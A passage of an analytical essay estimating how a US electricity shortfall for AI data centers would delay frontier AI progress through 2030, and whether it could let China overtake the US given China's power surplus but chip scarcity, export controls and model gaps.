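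Switching off every chip more than two years old would be expensive, but owners could switch off only the oldest ones. Smith and colleagues normally assume that an AI chip runs for five years. When they shorten this to four, US data centers use 590 TWh in 2030 instead of 649, an average of 6.7 GW less. If grid connections shrank in proportion, this would free about 13 GW of connection capacity, as much as the smallest shortfall.

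If owners cannot move the newest chips into older buildings, they lose 44% of their computing instead of 17%, and the longest delay grows from 2.5 to 7.6 months. Being able to swap chips between sites therefore matters more than the size of the existing fleet.

**Moving chips away from users.** Suppose research takes 60% of a developer's computing and serving users takes the other 40%, about the split that Epoch AI estimated for Anthropic in 2025. If the developer lost 36% of its computing and spread the loss evenly, research and service would each lose 36%. If it cut service by half, research would lose 27%. It could avoid cutting research at all by cutting service by about 90%, but few companies could survive the loss of revenue.

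Such cuts might be easier if users accepted cheaper models. In an analysis of a coming shortage of computing power, Epoch AI expects higher prices for frontier models to push everyday users toward smaller ones. Efficiency is improving so fast that these smaller models may be no worse than the ones those users have now, so a developer could free some chips without losing as many customers as the percentages suggest.

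Two of these measures together could remove the delay. If owners switched off their oldest chips and lost only 17% of their computing, developers could keep all their research going by cutting service by about 43%. But that would use up most of their room to adjust, so a second shortfall of the same size would cause a delay.

**Chips are scarce too.** Smith and colleagues also test a case in which 15% fewer AI chips reach US data centers. Companies would then have chips for only about 59 of the 69 GW. With power for 44 GW, the power shortage would reduce their computing by 25% instead of 36%. If 36% fewer chips arrived, the chip shortage would still delay AI, but the power shortage would add no further delay.

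**Growth rates.** The growth rates affect the delay less than most of these physical and business assumptions do. If computing would have grown 3.3-fold a year without the shortfall, the average since 2022 in Epoch AI's sales data, the delay is 2.2 to 4.5 months. Whitfill and colleagues' confidence interval for algorithmic progress runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold a year. The low end changes the shortest delay to 3.4 months and the high end changes it to 1.2 months, while the longest delay stays the same.

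A slow recovery has the largest effect of any change in the table. It raises the longest delay from about six months to 22, and it is the only change that lengthens a delay from months to years.

### How fast power has to grow after 2028

The three one-time cases require a very fast recovery, because power has to grow by 79% a year for the remaining computing to grow 2.5-fold annually while chips improve by 40%. In the 25 GW case, the industry adds 44 GW in the four years to the end of 2028, an average of 11 GW a year. It would then have to add 35 GW in 2029 and 62 GW in 2030 to avoid falling further behind.

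The following table shows the delay if it adds less, relative to the path without a shortfall. Each range runs from the shortest to the longest delay.

| Power added in 2029, then 2030 | Delay of a milestone due at the end of 2029 (months) | Delay of a milestone due at the end of 2030 (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 35 GW, then 62 GW | 2.5–5.9 | 2.5–5.9 |
| 13 GW, then 17 GW (30% a year) | 5–15 | 7–22 |
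| 11 GW, then 11 GW | 5–19 | 8–30 |
| 6 GW, then 6 GW (13% a year) | 6–24 | 10–36 |

The delay therefore lasts months rather than years only if power supply keeps growing in proportion to its existing size after the gap opens. Adding the same 11 GW every year is not enough; the additions have to get larger, as the plans for chips do.

The last row matches the fourth case above. If chips improve by 40% a year and power grows by only 13% a year, the log growth rate of computing halves.

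Waggs estimates a gap of 122 GW by 2030. In Waggs' table, new demand rises from 68 GW by 2028 to 152 GW by 2030, but supply stays at 30 GW and there are no workarounds after 2028. Companies would have only a fifth of the new power they wanted, and the formulas give a delay of 9 to 21 months. But developers would be very unlikely to stop buying generators when electricity was most valuable to them.

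The longest delays are also measured against a growth path that may be unachievable even without a power shortage. If power demand grew by 79% a year after 2028, it would rise from 69 GW to 220 GW by the end of 2030 and about 700 GW by the end of 2032, more than half the capacity of all US power plants today. Epoch AI uses 100 GW as an aggressive assumption for 2030 and is skeptical of an estimate of around 250 GW, which would cost $7.5 trillion at $30 billion per gigawatt.

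Chips or money would probably have slowed growth before then, so a power shortage would not be the cause of that part of the delay. Suppose that after 2028, chips or money would have limited computing growth to 1.82-fold a year even with plenty of power, and that the available power allowed the same growth rate. The 25 GW shortfall would then delay later milestones by 3 to 9 months rather than 7 to 22.

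### What US capacity data show

The United States added more power capacity in 2025 than in any year since 2002, and the additions planned for 2026 would be 62% larger, according to the EIA. But only a small part of this capacity could run a data center around the clock. The plans for 2026 include 43.4 GW of solar, 24 GW of batteries, 11.8 GW of wind and just 6.3 GW of natural gas.

These plants provide about 18 GW of dependable capacity under Epoch AI's discounts for solar and gas and CSIS's discount for onshore wind. Batteries generate nothing, though they can supply a data center for a few hours of peak demand. pv magazine (2026) reports that fossil fuel capacity is still shrinking on net, so some of the 18 GW will only replace plants that close.

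Data centers will have to share the new power with other customers. Smith and colleagues calculate that data centers will account for 33% of the growth in US electricity use between 2024 and 2030, and that other customers will add 926 TWh. A third of the 18 GW would give data centers 6 GW, and half would give them 9 GW. If new grid plants were the only source and additions stayed at this level, the delay would be near the bottom of the table.

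Gas should contribute more by 2028. If GE Vernova and Siemens expand as planned and US customers keep their share of sales, the two companies would supply the US with about 16 GW of turbines a year, or 12.5 GW of usable capacity. With the same solar and wind additions as in 2026, the country would gain about 25 GW a year. A third to a half of that would give data centers 8 to 13 GW. This estimate is probably low because it leaves out Mitsubishi Heavy, fuel cells and smaller generators. Still, even the full 25 GW would be less than the 35 GW needed in 2029.

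Morgan Stanley's October figures, which are a more direct measure, imply that data centers will have 62 GW of new power by 2028 and 83.5 GW by 2029. That is an increase of 35% in a year when the bank expects demand to rise by 70%. This is slightly better than the 30% row. The 2029 figure is closer to a minimum than a forecast because it counts mainly equipment that suppliers have already bought.

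Flexible demand is the largest source that could close the remaining gap quickly. Data centers could make room for 76 GW by cutting their use at peak times, according to the study cited by Epoch AI. That would cover all the power needed in 2029 and two-thirds of the power needed in 2030. Flexible demand could provide this capacity only once, and utilities have not tried it on that scale.

Current data therefore make a halt in power growth unlikely, but they do not show that the recovery would be fast enough to limit the delay to a few months. With the power supply now expected, a milestone due at the end of 2030 would come about 7 to 22 months late if chips and money would otherwise have allowed computing to grow 2.5-fold a year. The delay would be shorter if chips or money would have held growth below that rate anyway.

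Much of the supply for 2030 depends on orders companies place well before the gap appears. CSIS warns that five years is a short time in the power sector. Given the wait times Epoch AI reports, a developer that waited until the end of 2028 to order equipment would get power from small gas turbines in the second half of 2030, and from a combined-cycle plant no earlier than the end of 2031.

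## Whether a US power shortfall would give China the lead

A US delay of a few months could end the country's lead in AI if Chinese developers are only a few months behind and have all the power they need. The argument that this will happen is that China adds generating capacity far faster than the United States and that power limits how much AI computing a country can run, so China will eventually overtake the United States.

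Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, used this argument a year earlier to claim that "China is going to win the AI race", according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI finds the same reasoning in the essay series *Situational Awareness* and in an episode of the Dwarkesh podcast. Huang had a business reason to make the claim, since a ban on selling advanced chips to China looks less useful if China is going to win anyway. Nvidia has long lobbied for permission to make those sales, as the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes.

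Roytburg (2025) reported in the Fortune article *AI experts return from China stunned* that Rui Ma, the founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, had toured the country's AI hubs and found that people there "treated energy availability as a given". David Fishman, who studies China's electricity system, explained that the Chinese state pays for power plants before anyone needs them, while US investors want their money back in three to five years, and a power project can take a decade. He expected the gap between the two countries to keep growing.

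### Power in China and the United States

The first premise is true. China had 4,160 GW of generating capacity at the end of October 2026, 10.9% more than a year earlier, according to official statistics reported in 新华网's *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦* (2026). The increase of about 409 GW is nearly a third of the capacity of all US power plants. Capacity grew even faster in 2025, by 16.1%, with 315 GW of new solar and 119 GW of new wind, according to pv magazine India's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). That percentage implies growth of about 540 GW from all sources.

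| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Total capacity (GW) | 4,160 (October 2026) | 1,281 (end of 2025) |
| Growth in 2025 (GW) | about 540 | 53 |
| Latest yearly growth (GW) | about 409 (to October 2026) | 86 (planned for 2026) |
| Dependable part of the latest growth (GW) | about 160 | about 18 |
| Average output as a share of capacity | 33% | 40% |

The Chinese growth figures are net of plants that closed, while the US figures from the EIA count only new plants, so the real gap is slightly larger. The estimates of dependable capacity use the same discounts for both countries. In the year to October, China's solar capacity grew by about 186 GW, its wind capacity by 118 GW and everything else by 105 GW. Counting solar at 20%, wind at 34% and the rest at 80%, the rate used for US gas plants, gives about 160 GW of dependable capacity. China is adding roughly nine times as much as the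 United States.

Much of that capacity already has customers. Fishman told Fortune that China's yearly growth in electricity demand exceeds Germany's total consumption. But China also has spare capacity. Its power plants ran for an average of 2,406 hours in the first ten months of 2026, 214 fewer than a year earlier, according to 每日经济新闻's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦，同比增长10.9%* (2026). If they had run as much as in 2025, they would have produced nearly 120 GW more on average, which is more than Epoch AI expects all US AI data centers to need in 2030. Some of the decline reflects solar's growing share of capacity, so the real slack is smaller.

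A grid's reserve margin is its capacity beyond peak demand, as a percentage of that demand. Fishman put China's at 80% to 100% or more, compared with about 15% for a typical US regional grid. These figures may not be comparable, because US grid operators count only part of their solar and wind capacity. If Fishman counted all of China's, its advantage is smaller than it looks, since solar and wind made up 47% of China's capacity in 2025 but produced only 22% of its electricity, according to gov.cn (2026), the Chinese government's website. China could also restart idle coal plants, which Fishman called undesirable but "doable", whereas CSIS finds "effectively no 'spare capacity'" in the United States as a whole.

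Slow growth in the US power supply in the past is weak evidence that the country cannot build more plants. Epoch AI points out that electricity prices, adjusted for inflation, have hardly changed in twenty years. If demand had outgrown the country's ability to build, prices should have risen. The United States mostly did not need more plants until AI came along.

### Chips are scarcer than power in China

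The second premise fails for China, at least for now. Power may well be the binding constraint on US data centers through 2028, but in China the scarcest input is chips. Estimates of each country's share of AI computing differ mainly in what they count:

| Estimate | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project: advanced chips in 2024 | 75% | 15% |
| Epoch AI: location of chips sold since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
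| Epoch AI: ownership at the end of 2025 | not given | just over 5% |

The first row comes from AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*. The second row, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, is based on customs records and includes chips that China makes itself. The third row, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, excludes smuggled chips, and the Chinese share it measures has been falling.

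The last two rows agree once smuggling is included. The world had the equivalent of 17.1 million H100 chips, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so a 5% share is about 860,000. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought another 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Together that is about 1.5 million, or 9% of the world total. Epoch AI also estimates that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's computing power, which would put China's total nearer 2 million.

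Such a fleet needs very little power by Chinese standards. Even if every chip used as much electricity as those in Huawei's largest known AI data center, 1.5 to 2 million H100-equivalents would draw only 4 to 5 GW. That is about 0.1% of China's generating capacity, and the country adds that much dependable capacity in less than two weeks. More power plants would not give Chinese developers more computing, because they don't have enough unpowered chips to use the extra electricity.

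Chinese factories are unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese AI chipmaker, to produce less than 4% as much computing as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. The 2028 projection is based on Nvidia having 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and getting nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte, which makes a 99-fold difference. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories could supply, its output would be only 11% of Nvidia's.

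SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is more optimistic about China's chip supply. It estimates that SMIC, a Chinese chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of processors a year for Huawei's Ascend line if it used all its advanced factories for them. The estimate doesn't cover the memory that these processors need to run AI, and it suggests that China's main constraint is memory rather than processors.

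Chinese chips also have weaker software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes it as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years. Chinese developers are also limited by money, as the six leading Chinese AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

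### Export controls in late 2026

China's chip shortage depends partly on US policy, which moved in two directions in November 2026. The government already banned selling advanced AI chips to Chinese companies without a license, but not renting them. Alibaba and ByteDance were training their best models on such chips in Southeast Asian data centers, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites.

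A new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), closes much of this gap. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data center abroad needs a license if they know the data center will provide a significant volume of computing to Chinese companies. Data centers that already do so have 90 days to get a license. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online stores and social networks.

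Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license too, unless the buyer is a US company that meets reporting requirements. The requirement addresses the risk that chips are smuggled on to China. China recorded $3.8 billion worth of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China, which Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) also mentions Megaspeed, a Chinese company that bought chips from Nvidia in deals worth $12 billion. Some of those chips may have gone to China.

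The BIS rule on remote access to GPUs took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026). If officials enforce it, Chinese developers will depend more on chips inside China, so they would use more of China's power and less of Malaysia's, but would have fewer chips.

At the same time, officials were letting more chips into China directly. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security had pressed staff to approve sales of Nvidia's H200 faster. The Treasury and the National Security Council, rather than the bureau, wrote the remote-access rule, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

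The Council on Foreign Relations paper *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that sales of three million H200 chips to China would give it more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so three million would more than double China's present stock of computing power. The chips would need around 5 GW of electricity, which China could supply easily but a US developer might have to wait years to get.

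### How much power the less efficient chips use up

Chinese chips do less computing per watt, which cancels part of China's power advantage. Huawei's AI data center in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s and 170 MW of IT power, or 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Epoch AI puts the site's computing capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's, which implies that Colossus 2 has the equivalent of about 1.16 million H100s. Colossus 2 runs on 946 MW, or 0.82 kW per H100-equivalent, so the Huawei site needs about 2.6 times as much power for the same computing.

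The gap will widen as US companies install newer chips. A site using Nvidia's Rubin chips needs about 0.36 kW of IT power per H100-equivalent, based on the power and 8-bit speed given earlier. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will have 141,000 H100-equivalents on 351 MW in early 2028, or 2.5 kW each, about seven times as much. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger uses the older Ascend 910B and 910C chips, so newer Ascend chips might need less power per H100-equivalent.

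| Chips compared | Power needed by the Chinese chips for equal computing | Computing that China's new power could run, relative to that of the US |
|---|---|---|
| Equally efficient chips | same | 9 times |
| Horinger and Colossus 2 | 2.6 times | 3.4 times |
| Horinger in 2028 and Rubin | 7 times | 1.3 times |

Inefficient chips would use up most of China's ninefold advantage in new dependable power. The last column assumes that each country gives AI the same share of its new capacity, but China could give AI a larger share if it had the chips. The United States will have about 25 GW of AI data centers at the end of 2026 on the growth path used in the previous section. China would need at most 65 GW to match them with chips like Horinger's, or about five months' growth in its dependable capacity.

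Building the chips would be much harder. The forum post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* estimated that Huawei had enough parts for 1.1 million Ascend 910C chips, which would do as much 16-bit computing as about 350,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. That would only match OpenAI's Abilene campus, and Huawei had imported all the memory and processors.

### How much computing the United States would have to lose

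A US power shortfall could put China ahead only by reducing US computing, because it wouldn't give China any chips. Epoch AI estimates from customs data that the United States has 7.2 times as much AI computing as China, so the United States would have to lose 86% of its computing to fall to China's level.

None of the one-time shortfalls in the previous section comes close to erasing the US lead in computing. The United States would still have 4.6 times as much computing as China if it lost 36% of its own, as in the 25 GW case, and 2.6 times as much if it lost 64%, as in the 44 GW case. Any chips that US companies sent abroad for lack of power would also stay under their control.

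The comparison changes if the United States sells its best chips to China. Astral Codex Ten cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much computing each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, and ten times as much with smuggling at the usual rate. If the government also allowed large exports of an advanced chip then under discussion, the United States would add about twice as much. In that case, a 36% loss of US additions would leave the United States adding 1.3 times as much as China, and a 64% loss would leave it adding less. A power shortfall could therefore put China ahead in new computing, but only if chip exports had already removed most of the US advantage.

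The leading US and Chinese projects may be closer in computing power than the two countries are. The AI Futures Project assumed that China had 15% of the world's computing and imagined it pooling two-thirds of that in one national project, which would have 10% of the world's total. It expected the leading US company to have 15% to 20%. If that company lost 36% of its chips, it would be left with 10% to 13% of the original total, hardly more than the Chinese project. With Epoch AI's figure of 10% for China's share, the Chinese project would have less than 7%, and the US company would stay well ahead. The US government could also arrange for some US computing to be pooled.

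### How far ahead US models are

Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than these ratios suggest. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model, which is Chinese, was about three months behind the best public closed models in December 2026. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

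A 7.2-fold advantage should be worth 11 to 26 months by the formulas used earlier for lost computing. Astral Codex Ten similarly equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years. The difference suggests that Chinese developers get a lot of help from sources other than their own chips. The AI Futures Project notes that algorithms leak easily, because researchers change jobs, publish papers and can learn a lot about a model just by talking to it. Anthropic stresses distillation, accusing Chinese laboratories of creating thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of US models and train their own on them. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, but OpenAI and Google have made the same complaint.

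The public gap is also an imperfect measure of the US lead. US developers have stronger models they have not released. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners. If the best unreleased US model is three months ahead of the best public one, a public gap of three months means the actual lead is six. Chinese laboratories may also hold back models. Anthropic observes that they increasingly keep their best ones private, so the best downloadable model may not be the best Chinese model.

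The 25 GW shortfall would delay frontier AI by 2.5 to six months, about as long as the measured gap. It might seem that such a delay would erase the lead. But if Chinese developers learn partly from US models, a delay in those models holds them back as well. A simple formula shows the effect:

remaining lead = original lead − US delay × (1 − share of the delay that carries over to China)

Suppose the United States leads China by three months and a power shortfall delays US progress by six. If China isn't delayed at all, it ends up three months ahead. If China is delayed by half as much as the United States, the two countries are level, and if it is delayed by the full six months, the United States keeps its three-month lead. With an original lead of six and a half months, the United States stays ahead in every case, though by only half a month if China isn't delayed.

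No one has measured how much would carry over, and the share would probably shrink as the gap closed, because there would be less to copy. A Chinese developer that caught up would have to find the next improvements itself, with far fewer chips for experiments. Keeping new models private also leaves less to copy, since outsiders can't distill a model they can't use.

A six-month US delay could still narrow the lead enough to matter. Anthropic argues that a neck-and-neck race would push companies in both countries to release models without careful testing and make governments reluctant to regulate.

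### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's paper, published in May 2026, describes two possible outcomes for 2028, by which time the company expects transformative AI. In the first, the United States has closed the loopholes in its export controls and stopped most distillation. Its models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. In the second, it has done neither, or has loosened the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Chinese companies and government agencies also adopt AI faster, so they gain a comparable advantage from somewhat weaker models.

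The paper counts "abundant and cheap energy" among China's strengths, but power does not determine the outcome of either scenario. Anthropic thinks China lacks the chips and the money to use that energy for AI. The paper cites a study estimating that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing as China's AI sector. Anthropic would benefit commercially from such controls, though its view of the chip gap agrees with the outside estimates above.

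In the first scenario, a delay of 2.5 to six months would cut a US lead of 12 to 24 months to between six and 21.5 months, even if China were not delayed at all. In the second scenario, the same delay could remove the lead.

The AI Futures Project expected something between the two, with China three to six months behind through 2028. It thought energy would not be a big obstacle for the United States by 2027 or 2028, because companies could find enough power for the chips they had. Morgan Stanley's later forecasts of a US power shortfall in 2028 make that less certain, but they do not change the project's main point that China would still be short of chips.

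### After 2030

The case for China is stronger in the longer term, even according to some who expect the United States to stay ahead this decade. The AI Futures Project says China would be in a strong position if the fastest phase of AI progress came only in the 2030s. It expects China to make large numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if enforcement of export controls is mediocre. Strict enforcement that also covered chipmaking equipment could delay this to the late 2030s. Astral Codex Ten also expects China to solve its chip shortage sometime in the 2030s.

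Huawei's main hope for better chips is a design called LogicFolding, which stacks circuits to make up for older manufacturing methods. Epoch AI does not expect the first Ascend chip with this design until 2030. Even if that chip is good, producing it in large numbers would take time, so China is unlikely to take full advantage of its electricity supply with its own chips before the early 2030s.

China may benefit from its electricity supply even without the best models. According to Astral Codex Ten, China's strategy is to accept models one to two years behind and put them to use faster in factories, robots and weapons. Running models for millions of machines takes electricity as well as chips, so cheap power helps China do this even if US companies still train the best models. The strategy would fail if the leading AI systems improved so fast that a model one or two years older was too weak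 to compete.

A lasting US power limit would bring forward the date when China catches up in computing. Suppose the United States has 7.2 times as much computing as China at the end of 2028. It then loses 36% of that computing, and its growth slows from 2.5-fold to about 1.58-fold a year, while China's computing keeps growing 2.5-fold a year. China would catch up about 3.3 years later, in the spring of 2032. Without a US shortfall, and with both countries' computing growing at the same rate, China would never catch up.

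Such growth would eventually strain even China's grid. If China had 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, it would have about 670 million by the spring of 2032. With chips as inefficient as Horinger's, they would need roughly 1,700 GW, or 40% of the country's present generating capacity. If Chinese chips became 40% more efficient every year, about 200 GW would be enough. But Chinese chipmakers may not improve that fast without the most advanced manufacturing equipment, and China could then run short of power for AI too.
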